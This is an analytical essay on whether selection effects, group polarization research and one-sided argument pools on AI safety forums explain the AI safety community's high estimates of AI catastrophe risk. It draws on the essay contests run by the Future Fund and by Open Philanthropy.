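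In *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, the philosopher Helen De Cruz (2018) asked academic philosophers of religion why they had specialised and whether their religious beliefs had changed. Seventeen (12.2%) had gone from belief to unbelief, often as undergraduates who had met philosophical objections to theism, and thirteen (9.4%) had gone the other way, a net loss of four believers. If the answers are accurate, most of the believers in this group already believed before they studied philosophy, so studying it did not create the group's theist majority.

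But a small net change can hide a lot of persuasion. If 100 of the roughly 140 respondents started out as believers, then 17% of the believers stopped believing, and about a third of the unbelievers (13 of 40) became believers. Unbelievers who entered the field would have been about twice as likely to change their minds as believers. The same could be true of AI safety. Most members might have arrived worried, and the arguments might still have persuaded many of the few who weren't.

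Some respondents also reported changes other than conversion. Another blog, Skeptic Ink, published a breakdown, apparently from an earlier count of the same survey, in which 25% of respondents said philosophy had tempered their beliefs, 9.6% said it had polarized them, and about 24% reported no change.

All these figures are self-reported. De Cruz warns that respondents may not know what influenced them, and that philosophers, who like to think of themselves as guided by argument, may play down other causes. The survey also covered only people who were still in the field, so it missed any philosopher who had lost her faith and moved to another specialism. De Cruz's results are therefore better evidence about who joins the field than about who leaves it.

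### Where the first worries came from

Selection can gather people who hold a belief, but it cannot create the belief. For philosophers of religion, the original source is clearly upbringing. De Cruz quotes the medieval theologian al-Ghazālī, who noticed in his youth that Christian children grew up to be Christians, Jewish children to be Jews and Muslim children to be Muslims. Very few people are raised to expect an AI catastrophe, so that belief must usually have another source.

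Many outsiders are already worried about AI. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 26% of AI researchers gave at least a 25% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The worked example assumed that only 15% of outsiders would put the risk above 20%, so a real community that recruited from AI research would have more candidates than the example allows. It could find all its members among these worried researchers without persuading anyone.

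But selection does not explain why recruits were already worried when they joined. Members of the community have published their arguments for decades, and some recruits must have acquired their high estimates of the risk by reading them. These recruits count as cases of selection because they held their estimates before joining, even though the community's arguments had changed their minds. The first members are even harder to explain by selection, since they had no community to join. They must have reached their conclusions in some other way, whether through sound reasoning, temperament or science fiction.

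Newcomers may also bring a temperament instead of an estimate. A student who enjoys abstract arguments and takes strange futures seriously may have no opinion about AI when she arrives, and settle on 30% within a year. In that case, selection explains why the community has so many people who were open to the idea, but her estimate came from something that happened after she arrived. The claim that members brought their beliefs with them is strongest for people who already had a high estimate and weakest for people who had never considered the question.

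### Selection among AI developers

Selection also affects who builds AI. People who think advanced AI will probably kill everyone have a strong reason not to help build it, and people who expect it to cure diseases have a strong reason to apply. In another LessWrong discussion, one participant argued that the community strengthens this selection when it urges worried people to stay out of ordinary AI research, and that the field may end up with a consensus that there is no danger as a result.

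Equal filtering, however, will distort the safety community's median more than the developers' as long as high estimates are unusual among outsiders. Take the same outsiders as before, with a median of 5%, and suppose that everyone above 20% refuses to work in AI development. The median falls only to about 3.8%, because 85% of the group remains. Keeping only the people above 20%, by contrast, raised the median to 31%.

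Selection also doesn't keep all worried people out of AI development. Many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2024 were worried and had not left the field. Some worried people join AI companies to make the technology safer, as Hubinger has at Anthropic, so the two populations overlap.

Movement between the groups can lower the average estimate in both without anyone changing their opinion. If a researcher with an estimate of 20% leaves a company where the average is 16% and joins a safety organisation where the average is 34%, both averages fall, because her estimate is above the first and below the second.

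Expertise complicates the comparison further. One LessWrong participant, whose own estimate was about 5%, argued that deep knowledge of machine learning and neuroscience makes people less susceptible to many of the arguments for catastrophe, but conceded that selection on both sides could explain part of the pattern. If so, neither group's estimates are a neutral baseline for the other's. A better baseline would be people who understand the technology but have not yet chosen a career in it, such as first-year machine-learning students.

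## The case for group polarization: why discussion makes groups more extreme

Since the 1960s, dozens of laboratory experiments have found that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned. Selection cannot explain these changes in a group's average, because the experimenter decides who belongs to each group and members don't leave when they disagree. If a short conversation among strangers can shift a group's views, years of conversation among colleagues might explain much of the gap between the AI safety community's estimates of AI risk and everyone else's.

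### From the risky shift to group polarization

The research began with a master's thesis in management at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (Stoner, 1961) tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. Participants read roughly a dozen dilemmas and advised the person in each one. In a typical dilemma, an electrical engineer with a secure but modestly paid job receives an offer from a new company that would pay more but might fail. Participants marked the lowest chance of the company succeeding, such as 3 in 10 or 7 in 10, at which he should accept the offer. They then met in groups of about six, discussed each dilemma and agreed on an answer. The groups usually accepted a lower chance of success than their members had on average before the discussion.

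Other researchers found the same "risky shift", which also appeared when people answered again on their own, even two to six weeks later. Early theories tried to explain why groups like risk. One of them, listed in Simply Psychology's *Group Polarization in Psychology*, was that people in a group feel less responsible for the outcome.

Then researchers found dilemmas that made groups more cautious. In one, a married man with two school-age children and no savings considers selling his life insurance to buy shares in a little-known company. Before any discussion, most people advise him to be careful, and discussion makes them more cautious still. Shared responsibility can't explain this, because it should make groups bolder about every dilemma. In both kinds of dilemma, discussion strengthened the advice people already favoured.

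Not every experiment fitted the new pattern. In *Group Risk-Taking in a Two-Choice Situation*, Zajonc, Wolosin and colleagues (1969) had 84 male undergraduates guess, for small sums of real money, which of two lights would come on next. In one version, one light came on 60% of the time and paid 1 cent for a correct guess, while the other came on 40% of the time and paid 1.5 cents, so both bets were worth 0.6 cents on average. After 180 guesses alone, some students made another 180 in groups of three that had to agree on each guess. They chose the riskier light 51.6% of the time alone and 46.6% of the time in groups. When the lights came on 80% and 20% of the time, students working alone mostly chose the safer one, but the groups moved towards risk, though the change narrowly missed statistical significance. If discussion always strengthened a leaning, those groups should have become more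 cautious. However, the students saw the result of every guess within seconds and had little to argue about, so the task is a poor model of a debate about AI.

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni (1969) moved the research from risk to attitudes and named group polarization. They asked French secondary-school pupils, in groups of four, to rate statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans on a scale from −3 to +3. Each pupil answered alone, and then the group discussed each statement and agreed on a rating. According to *Group-Induced Extremization*, a review of the early experiments written by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, the average attitude to de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18, while the average attitude to Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09.

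The pupils then answered alone again, and the shift remained. Private answers after the discussion can distinguish a real change of opinion from the effect of a voting rule, because a group's decision can become more extreme even if no member changes their mind. Suppose three people each favour a risky option 30% of the time, independently, and decide by majority vote. The group will choose the risky option only about 22% of the time.

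David Myers and George Bishop (1970) tested what happens when like-minded people talk only to each other. They sorted American high-school students into small groups by how racially prejudiced they were, and had them discuss issues such as whether property owners should be free to refuse black buyers, without having to reach agreement. On a scale from −9 to +9, where negative numbers meant more prejudice, the average in the prejudiced groups fell from −1.10 before discussion to −3.01 after, while the average in the unprejudiced groups rose from 2.94 to 3.41. The gap between them grew from about 4 points to 6.4. Students who answered twice without a discussion in between did not change, so retaking the test cannot explain the result.

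The prejudiced groups accounted for about four-fifths of the widening, so two groups that each lean clearly one way can still shift by very different amounts. The shifts were also modest. The French pupils moved by 5% to 8% of the scale, and even the prejudiced students by 11%.

### Extreme groups without extreme members

The average position of a group can become more extreme while its members become more moderate. Lamm and colleagues illustrate this with four people at +5, +2, +1 and −2, whose average is +1.5. If the discussion persuades only the dissenter, who moves from −2 to a neutral 0, the average rises to +2 even though nobody's view has become more extreme.

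They argue that minorities giving way to majorities explains much of the early evidence. Most of the groups in the experiments had a majority on one side and a minority on the other, and a minority hears more arguments for the majority's side and feels pressure to conform. But they don't think this explains all of the evidence, because one study found that individuals' positions also became more extreme when most or all of a group's members had started on the same side.

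A similar process could raise the average in an AI safety organisation. If a newcomer at 2% joins four colleagues at 30% and discussion moves the newcomer to 17%, the average of the five rises from about 24% to 27%, even though the four colleagues are no more worried than before. This is much less alarming than members radicalising one another, but researchers could not distinguish the two from a survey of the group's average.

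The review also mentions Willem Doise (1971), who reanalysed data from an experiment in which people estimated the likelihood of various events from 0% to 100%, and found that their estimates moved further from the midpoint after discussion. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization*, a later summary of eleven experiments, most of them German, also covers group discussion of probability estimates. So the effect extends beyond tastes and moral attitudes. But it would raise low estimates of AI risk only if members think of their view as "more worried than most people" and not as "catastrophe is unlikely".

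### Persuasive arguments

Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein (1974) proposed that people shift because of what they learn from one another. Each member knows only some of the arguments in the group's argument pool and forms an opinion by weighing those. If most members lean towards one side, that is usually because most of the arguments in the pool favour it. The arguments that only one or two members know will then mostly favour that side too. During discussion, the members who lean that way therefore hear more new arguments for their side than against it, and move further towards it.

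Suppose a group of four has a pool of six arguments for a claim and two against, all of equal weight. Each member knows two arguments for it and one against, a balance of +1, and together they know all eight. If they share everything, each member will know all eight, a balance of +4. Everyone will have moved further in the direction they already leaned, without anyone exaggerating, flattering or giving in to pressure.

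If all four members had known the same three arguments, nobody would have learned anything new from the discussion, and everyone would have stayed at +1. The theory therefore predicts that a group whose members already agree will polarize only if they agree for different reasons.

The same arithmetic can produce a large change in a risk estimate. Suppose each member puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5% (odds of 1:19) before hearing any arguments, each argument for the danger doubles the odds, and each argument against it halves them. A balance of +1 gives odds of 2:19, or about 10%, and a balance of +4 gives odds of 16:19, or about 46%. Whether members are right to move that far depends on whether the eight arguments are a fair sample of all the good ones and whether each adds something new.

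Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, varied the number of arguments people received and how persuasive those arguments were, and found that both made a difference. The number of arguments had an effect of its own, which conflicts with one version of the theory, in which people take a weighted average of the arguments they know. If someone knows two arguments for a claim and one against, and then learns two more for and one more against, the arguments still favour the claim by two to one. Their average strength has not changed, so this version predicts that the person's opinion won't change either. The finding suggests that people do something closer to adding the arguments up. If so, members of a community could become more confident simply by hearing more arguments of the kind they already know.

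Members of real groups tell each other less than the worked example assumes. Stasser and Titus (1985) distinguished shared information, which every member has before the discussion, from unshared information, which only one member has. They found in experiments that groups spend much of their time on what everyone already knows. Part of the reason is probability. If each person has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one member of a group of four comes up half the time, while a fact known to all four comes up 94% of the time. According to persuasive-arguments theory, only new facts can change anyone's position, so a discussion that mostly repeats what everyone knows should cause less polarization than one in which members pool everything they know.

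### Social comparison

Discussion may make a group more extreme even if nobody offers an argument. People also compare their opinions with other people's, and most want to compare favorably. In a group that admires people who take AI risk seriously, a member who puts the risk at 20% might think of herself as unusually worried until she hears colleagues say 30% and 40%. She might then raise her estimate.

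She might respond by matching the group. But matching alone makes a group more uniform without raising its average. If three people at 20%, 30% and 40% all move to the average, they end at 30%. Matching raises the average only if members had misjudged one another beforehand, and experiments suggest that they often do. In one dilemma, a writer could give up a steady income from cheap westerns to attempt a serious novel. A typical participant advises the writer to try if the chance of success is at least 4 in 10, but guesses that most other people would want 5 or 6 in 10. People who held back because they expected to seem reckless learn during discussion that others are at least as bold, and move closer to what they privately preferred.

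She might also try to be slightly ahead of the group. If the members at 20% and 30% both move to 35%, just above the old average, and the member at 40% stays there, the new average is about 37%. The process could then repeat, because 35% is now below average.

Both forms of social comparison depend on what the group admires. If a community admired alarm, its risk estimates would drift upwards. Many members of the AI safety community also admire careful forecasting, and someone trying to impress them might give a moderate estimate with good reasons and wide error bars. Social comparison would then hold estimates down.

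Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron (1977) defended social comparison against Burnstein and Vinokur's claim that arguments explain the whole effect. They thought comparison gives people the motive to shift and arguments make the shift easier. For example, a member who already wants to sound more worried can do so comfortably once she has heard a respectable reason. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977) that several of their own studies showed persuasive arguments alone to be an adequate explanation.

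### Self-categorization

A third theory, self-categorization theory, says that people adopt whatever position seems most typical of a group they identify with. Which position is most typical depends on the outsiders with whom members compare themselves. It is the position with the largest difference from the outsiders' positions relative to its difference from other members' positions.

Suppose four members have estimates of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, an average of 35%, and they compare themselves with outsiders at 5%. The member at 40% is 35 points from the outsiders and about 13 points, on average, from the other members, a ratio of 2.6. The ratio is only 1.9 for the member at 30% and 2.25 for the member at 50%. So 40% is the most typical position, and members who conform to it will raise the average. If they instead compare themselves with outsiders at 90%, the member at 30% has the highest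 ratio, and conformity will lower the average.

Michael Hogg, John Turner and Graham Davidson (1990) tested this prediction with dilemmas like Stoner's. They expected a group to move towards risk if it faced a more cautious outside group, to move towards caution if it faced a riskier one, and to settle on its own average if it had outsiders on both sides. The results supported these predictions.

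The same people with the same arguments can move in opposite directions depending on their opponents, which is hard to explain by the argument pool alone. In the AI safety community, the theory implies that public disputes with sceptics could raise members' estimates, even when the sceptics offer good arguments, by reminding members that they are not sceptics themselves. Contact with people who think catastrophe is certain could moderate those estimates. Many members have both sceptical opponents and more alarmed colleagues, so the theory gives no clear prediction for the community as a whole.

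### Separating arguments from positions

In an ordinary discussion, people hear each other's arguments and learn each other's positions at the same time. Someone who explains why AI systems might resist being switched off usually also reveals that she is worried. To find out which of the two makes groups more extreme, experimenters gave people one without the other.

In some experiments, participants heard arguments without learning the positions of the people who made them. They still shifted, which social comparison cannot easily explain, since they had nobody's position to match or exceed. In others, participants learned what other people had chosen but heard no reasons. When Myers (1978) did this, people gave riskier advice on dilemmas that already favoured risk and more cautious advice on those that favoured caution. A pure version of persuasive-arguments theory cannot easily explain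 this either. Its defenders can say that seeing a surprising answer prompts people to think up reasons for it, but this makes the theory harder to refute. Seeing positions alone usually produced smaller shifts than a lively discussion did.

Studying evenly split groups is another way to separate the theories, because both predict polarization when a majority favours one side. In a split group, social comparison suggests that each side will become more extreme, because each has its own idea of the admired position. Persuasive-arguments theory predicts that the sides will move closer together, because the new arguments each side hears mostly favour the other. Suppose two members know three arguments for a claim and one against, while two others know three against and one for. If the arguments balance overall, the theory predicts that everyone will become neutral once all the arguments are shared.

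*Depolarization of attitudes in groups* (1978) describes two experiments of this kind by Vinokur and Burnstein with 455 undergraduates. The two sides moved much closer together. The group's overall average also became somewhat more extreme, which is the usual polarization, but this shift was small by comparison. The sides converged less on popular topics, as one would expect if participants had already heard most of the arguments.

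These results suggest that the effect of a discussion depends heavily on who takes part. If an AI safety organisation brought in as many well-informed sceptics as worried researchers, the two groups' views should move closer together as they exchange arguments. The experiments also suggest that people who have followed the debate about AI risk for years should change their views less than undergraduates discussing something new, because they have probably heard the main arguments on both sides.

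In 1986, the psychologist Daniel Isenberg combined 33 effects from 21 articles to compare the two main theories. Measured as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the average effect was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and about 0.44 for social comparison. Isenberg concluded that both processes contribute and that arguments usually have the larger effect.

Experimenters designed these studies to make one mechanism easy to detect, for example by giving participants many strong arguments or by hiding the arguments altogether. A large effect therefore shows that a mechanism is powerful when conditions allow it to operate, but not how much it contributes to polarization in ordinary conversation or how often those conditions occur in a particular community.

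The kind of question seems to matter too. Martin Kaplan's research found that arguments dominate on questions with a factual element, such as whether a defendant is guilty, while comparison has more influence on questions of value, such as how long her sentence should be. Comparison also matters more, relative to arguments, when people answer in public and want harmony than when they answer in private and want to be right. The probability of an AI catastrophe is a factual question, which suggests arguments are the main influence. But nobody can check the answer soon, and people often state their estimates publicly under their own names, so comparison could also have considerable influence.

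### Repetition, memory and online discussion

Talking may also change the speaker's own view. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak. People who stated their view repeatedly became more extreme. The effect was stronger in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments and used them in their own.

Repetition is a more troubling explanation than the exchange of new arguments, because it can make people more confident without giving them new information. A researcher who has explained the case for AI risk to funders, students and journalists two hundred times may have become more confident each time, even if she learned nothing after the first year. Sceptics who repeat their own case could be affected in the same way.

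People may not notice that they have shifted. Jessica Keating and colleagues (2013) asked small groups of like-minded people to discuss whether Barack Obama or George W. Bush was the better president. The discussions polarized their attitudes, but participants underestimated the shift because they misremembered their earlier views. Members' own accounts of how they came to worry about AI may therefore be unreliable. Someone who now gives a 40% chance of catastrophe and sincerely recalls having always thought so may have started at 20%. Relying on her memory would then lead researchers to overestimate selection and underestimate within-person change.

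Later experiments reproduced the effect in other places and on other subjects. Japanese students judged a defendant in a traffic case to be more clearly guilty after discussing it, and French students disliked certain people more after sharing their bad impressions of them. Much of the AI safety community talks online, and studies of online discussion have given conflicting results. Choon-Ling Sia and colleagues (2002) found that groups polarized more when members could not see or identify one another. They attributed this to members offering more new arguments and trying more often to outdo one another. Jacqueline Taylor and John MacDonald (2002) studied a more realistic online discussion, which lasted two weeks, and found less polarization than they had expected.

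The conflict may come from the tasks, the time allowed or chance. It is a reason not to assume that the effect always grows with longer discussion.

### What brief discussions can tell us about a community

The experiments are good evidence that discussion causes change, because very little else happens between the two measurements. But someone who joined the AI safety community in 2019 has seen years of rapid progress in AI and had thousands of conversations, and the experiments cannot show how much of any rise in her estimate of AI risk came from each.

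They also don't show what happens when the discussion never ends. Persuasive-arguments theory implies that estimates should level off once members have heard one another's arguments. New members would move most, probably in their first months, and veterans would move only when someone produced a new argument. Attempts to stay slightly ahead of the group could continue for much longer. If such competition raised the average by 5 percentage points a year, a group that began at 25% would reach 75% in a decade. An unlimited climb is hard to believe, because the leaders surveyed in 2026 had a median of 25% even though many had worked in the field for years. Repetition should move estimates for longer than new arguments do, but not indefinitely, because people keep repeating themselves but can become only so certain.

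It is unclear whether colleagues polarize more than strangers. *The Group Risky Shift Effect as a Function of Affective Bonds*, Runyan's Michigan State University thesis, compared groups of friends with groups of strangers. Each group had to agree on a suitable gamble for someone outside it. Friends were significantly riskier than strangers, and groups that only gave advice were riskier than groups whose decision was binding. It made no difference whether the outsider was real or hypothetical, which is some reassurance that imaginary dilemmas are not misleading. But some research suggests that established groups polarize less than new ones, and that people polarize less about problems they know well. Both findings would make sense if old friends have already heard each other's arguments. The friends in Runyan's study knew each other but had not spent years discussing that gamble.

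Members of the AI safety community care about AI risk far more than most participants care about a laboratory task, which could strengthen polarization. According to the educational publisher EBSCO, Moscovici and Zavalloni found that polarization is likely when a subject means something to the group. But people who care about a subject may also have firmer opinions and better counterarguments, which would make them harder to sway than participants with mild opinions.

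The spread of the leaders' estimates is hard to reconcile with polarization across the whole community, because discussion in the laboratory usually brings members closer together as it moves their average. But people talk to those in their office and the few dozen others whose work they follow, not to the whole community. If each of these circles polarized around its own starting point, some would end with very high estimates and others with moderate ones, and the community would remain divided. The high estimates that one commenter attributed to staff at MIRI are consistent with this explanation, but selection explains them equally well, since people who agreed with MIRI's founders had the best reason to work there.

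If the laboratory shifts of 5% to 11% of the scale carried over to probabilities, they would move an estimate by 5 to 11 percentage points. The gap between the leaders' median and that of AI researchers in 2024 is 15 points. This comparison can't establish how much polarization has taken place, because an attitude scale is not a probability scale and a community might go through several shifts or none. But it suggests that a typical effect would be large enough to matter, though it might not account for the whole gap.

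Group polarization also requires an initial leaning, which discussion then strengthens. Experimenters either chose a question on which people already leaned one way or, like Myers and Bishop, put like-minded people together. In the AI safety community, much of that sorting happens when people decide whether to join. Selection may therefore determine the direction in which beliefs shift during discussion, even if discussion accounts for most of the later change.

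## One-sided argument pools on AI safety forums

Persuasive-arguments theory predicts that discussion will make a worried community more worried only if most of the arguments its members have not yet heard are reasons to worry. Members of the AI safety community exchange arguments on LessWrong, on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) and in introductory courses. Nobody appears to have published a count of the arguments in any of these places, so the evidence is indirect and comes from funding, votes and two contests that offered large sums for counterarguments.

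### Number, quality and novelty

The side with more arguments does not always have the stronger case. Ten arguments for danger with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each would together multiply the odds of catastrophe by about 2.6. A single counterargument that divides the odds by 3 would more than cancel them, so a careful reader who saw all eleven on a forum could end up slightly less worried.

The effect of discussion also depends on which arguments a reader already knows. Suppose a pool holds 60 arguments for danger and 20 against, all equally strong. A veteran who knows 57 of the 60 and 14 of the 20 has three arguments for danger left to hear and six against, so more discussion should make her less worried. If a newcomer who knows three for danger and one against hears ten of the remaining arguments at random, seven or eight will probably be for danger. If each argument multiplies or divides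 the odds of danger by 1.2, a net gain of five arguments for danger would raise her probability from 5% to about 12%.

Researchers would therefore learn very little from a count of posts alone. They would also need to know how good the arguments are and which ones each member has not yet heard.

### Who looks for arguments

Finding arguments takes time, and somebody usually has to pay for it. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the news site reports that Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million towards work on transformative AI since January 2024. A small circle of donors linked to effective altruism also funds many of the programmes that train safety researchers. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's own main funder.)

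People who spend years studying a danger will usually think of more ways it could happen than people who quickly dismissed it will think of reasons it couldn't. This is true even though safety research grants don't pay researchers to argue that AI is dangerous, and proving that a feared danger isn't real would be valuable work.

Suppose there are 100 good arguments on each side, and anyone who looks on one side has a 5% chance of finding each argument there. Thirty people looking for dangers would together find about 79 arguments, while three people looking for reassurance would find about 14. The pool would contain more than five times as many arguments for danger as for reassurance, even though equal numbers exist. With ten times as many people on each side, the totals would be about 100 and 79. A small field is therefore more likely than a large one to have a one-sided pool, even if the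 ratio of worried to sceptical researchers is the same.

Where researchers publish can keep the two sides apart. According to Transformer, some safety researchers publish mainly or first on LessWrong. Its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits authors whom existing members have come to trust, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they avoid the usual machine-learning venues. A common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

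Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions sustain the community's shared beliefs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites their work as a warning about intellectual monoculture. Their study is an ethnography, so it can show how a one-sided pool of arguments might form, but it doesn't measure how one-sided the pool is.

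Some filters remove arguments that AI is dangerous. Forum members generally accept that someone whose best reason for alarm is that she can see an easy way to build a catastrophic AI shouldn't publish it. AI companies also control what their staff publish. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced a much lower bar at the company than claims about its downsides. A forum's pool may therefore be missing strong arguments from both sides.

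### Which arguments get upvoted

Votes on the forums affect which arguments people see. On the EA Forum, votes from established members count for more. *Revisiting the karma system* argues that this lets a fairly small number of people decide what is most visible, which could encourage groupthink. Its author had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts but already had three to six times a beginner's strong voting power.

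The EA Forum also lets readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment and whether it is a good contribution. *Overall karma vs agreement karma* found a strong relationship between the two scores. One reader pointed out that people may overrate comments they agree with, which would be worrying, but that there may also be an innocent explanation, that true comments tend to attract both agreement and praise. The correlation alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

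One sceptical contributor reported being downvoted for giving standard definitions of machine-learning terms, and warned that downvotes can restrict a user's ability to post. The contributor also had about five long exchanges with other members over two months, and thought three of those members had changed their minds in some significant way. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that sceptical arguments can persuade members who engage with them and that low visibility may be the bigger obstacle.

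An article's votes may also depend on accidents, such as whether its first comment is positive or negative. *LW anchoring experiment* tested this informally on LessWrong, using mindless first comments. It reports a medium to large effect on the article's score, but the data did not fit the statistical assumptions, so there may have been no effect.

A better test would use the EA Forum's *AI skepticism* tag, which is for posts expressing doubt about the arguments for catastrophic or existential risk. A researcher could pair each tagged post with one that expresses worry, matched for length, date and the author's standing, and compare their scores. Outsiders would also need to rate anonymous copies of both, since a lower score might reflect a worse post. Nobody seems to have run this test.

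### What newcomers read

Introductory courses may matter more than any forum post, because newcomers have heard the fewest arguments. Ahmed and colleagues describe a hypothetical computer science student who joins a student group, reads books like Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of machines smarter than humans, and then finds the forums. They say this approximates a real path into the field.

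A course on preventing AI catastrophe can reasonably concentrate on how one might happen, just as a course on earthquake engineering concentrates on earthquakes. But people disagree much more about the probability of an AI catastrophe than about the existence of earthquakes, and a student may not notice that the course mostly assumes an answer about that probability.

There seems to be no published count of syllabus contents, though making one would be fairly easy. A researcher could sort the required readings by whether they argue that the risk is high, argue that it is low, or take no position. She would also list the distinct arguments, because ten readings might repeat one argument while a single survey of objections might contain twenty. Before the course, she would ask students which arguments they had already heard. An optional sceptical essay should count for less than a required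 one, since many students won't read it.

### The Future Fund's prize

Some counterarguments may be missing because nobody has written them down. An expert who finds the subject silly has little reason to spend a month refuting it. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered such experts a financial incentive. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) promised between $15,000 and $1.5 million for analyses that changed the fund's views or informed a panel of superforecasters.

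The main prizes were for changing Nick Beckstead's estimate of a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would go extinct or drastically curtail its potential because it lost control of AGI. The rest of the fund's team did not necessarily share this estimate. An analysis that moved the estimate to 7% or 35% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million. The fund also offered prizes for changing its estimates of the chance that AGI would arrive by 2043 (20%) and by 2100 (60%).

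These thresholds, if anything, favoured sceptics. Moving from 15% to 3% takes evidence that divides the odds by about 6, while moving to 75% takes evidence that multiplies them by 17. The fund also set aside $200,000 for a definitive critique of its position, even if the critique didn't move its estimates past a threshold. If the superforecasters thought the fund had wrongly refused someone a prize, it would pay on their recommendation.

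Potential critics still saw obstacles. Miles Brundage thought the announcement's style and choice of citations would put off people outside the community. Another commenter, Linch, thought three months was enough for someone who already had a finished argument or an unpublished draft, but too short to develop a new argument. The philosopher David Thorstad suggested adding a judge who was less worried about AI.

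The commenter nostalgebraist asked why the fund had not changed its views in response to criticism that Open Philanthropy had already paid for. It had commissioned expert reviews of its reports on AI timelines and on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. By nostalgebraist's reading, two of the three academic economists who reviewed the final growth report were strongly negative, and one put the probability of explosive growth at "Like 0% low". The report's author, Tom Davidson, replied that he had responded to every review and that the reviews were more favourable than these extracts suggested.

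Another reader then thanked nostalgebraist for summarising reviews that the reader hadn't known existed. Evidently, a published counterargument can still be new to an active forum member, as persuasive-arguments theory requires. However, these reviews were about growth and timing, and someone could accept all of them and still think AGI will be very dangerous when it arrives.

Commenters also disagreed about using forum votes to find the best entries. Geoffrey Miller thought votes and comments would help judges sort through hundreds of essays. Guy Raveh replied that the experts on these forums already shared the fund's views or were more pessimistic. A third commenter noted that half the winners of a recent Open Philanthropy essay competition had attracted almost no votes or discussion on the forum, and said the judges might have missed those essays if they hadn't promised to read everything.

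Sceptical entries sometimes scored well. Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page lists three essays with their scores. Katja Grace's "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" has 91 points, and Steven Byrnes's essay on defending the world against out-of-control AGI has 75. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's essay, which argues that AI won't take over the world by brilliant long-range planning, has 56. Three essays are too few to establish a pattern, and Grace was already well known in the community, but members clearly don't reject all scepticism.

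The contest never showed whether offering prizes could change the fund team's views, because FTX filed for bankruptcy and the team resigned. Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably go unpaid.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor, the AI Worldviews Contest, with $225,000 for six winners. Its employees judged the essays. Their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from loss of control, assuming AGI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5% to 50%. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the question.

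Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reports 135 submissions. One first prize went to an essay arguing from interest rates that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. The other went to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI's abilities after which it no longer behaves well. One of the second-prize essays gave a less than 1% chance that deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides its real goals during training, would arise by default.

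When a reader asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that the winning essays had not collectively moved the judges "a ton", but he gave no figures. He added that the winners were more sceptical than the judges because the contest sought the best challenges to the judges' views. The winners' scepticism therefore doesn't show that most of the 135 essays were sceptical, or that the judges thought the sceptics were right.

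Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament, whose results it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It therefore considered a record of what other people believed a stronger challenge than any of the essays it had solicited.

The judges might have changed their views so little because the essays were weak, because they had already heard the main points, or because they were hard to persuade. Forum members' reactions give some support to the first two explanations. Several thought the essay about markets was wrong or already refuted. Daniel Eth thought it was obvious that markets did not expect AGI soon, so he couldn't see what the judges had learned. Ted Sanders defended the essay, arguing that investors have strong financial reasons to be right and that their opinion is at least some evidence.

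Another winning essay combined survey answers by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives less weight to high estimates than an ordinary average does. If two people answer 1% and 50%, the ordinary average is about 25%, but the geometric mean of their odds gives about 9%. One commenter said the essay's headline figure should have been the ordinary average, 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla defended the method by citing its record in past forecasts and thought the real mistake was treating the steps towards catastrophe as independent.

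These criticisms are substantive, so it would be unfair to dismiss them as a worried community protecting its beliefs. But members may examine sceptical essays more closely than those that express worry about AI, in which case even fair criticism would make the argument pool more one-sided. Testing this would require the same readers to look for mistakes in equal numbers of both kinds of essay.

### When one-sidedness is deserved

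An argument pool may also lean towards the view that AI is dangerous because the better arguments support that view. One LessWrong participant worried that the site had far more arguments that alignment is hard than that it is easy. Another replied that it is also easier to find arguments that the Earth is round than that it is flat. The first participant objected that a round Earth has massive empirical support, while AI catastrophe does not.

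Both had a point. Honest people investigating a real danger would probably produce a lopsided count of arguments, so the count doesn't prove bias. But the comparison with the Earth's shape works only for someone who already knows that the arguments for danger are better, and people outside the community are still trying to find out whether they are.

Critics also publish widely outside the forums, where members can read them. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) catalogues their objections. One critic's reading list, *Against doom and pause AI*, collects essays chosen to overlap as little as possible. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) cites sceptical pieces from the news site The Conversation and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

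Members probably encounter some of this material on social media too. One analysis posted on the EA Forum started from about 50 hand-picked Twitter accounts, expanded to about 740 influential ones, and used AI to group them by view. The groups included people worried about catastrophe, people who want to build AGI quickly, advocates of open-source AI and sceptics who doubt that current methods will lead to AGI. The analysis did not count the accounts' arguments or show how often worried members read the sceptics.

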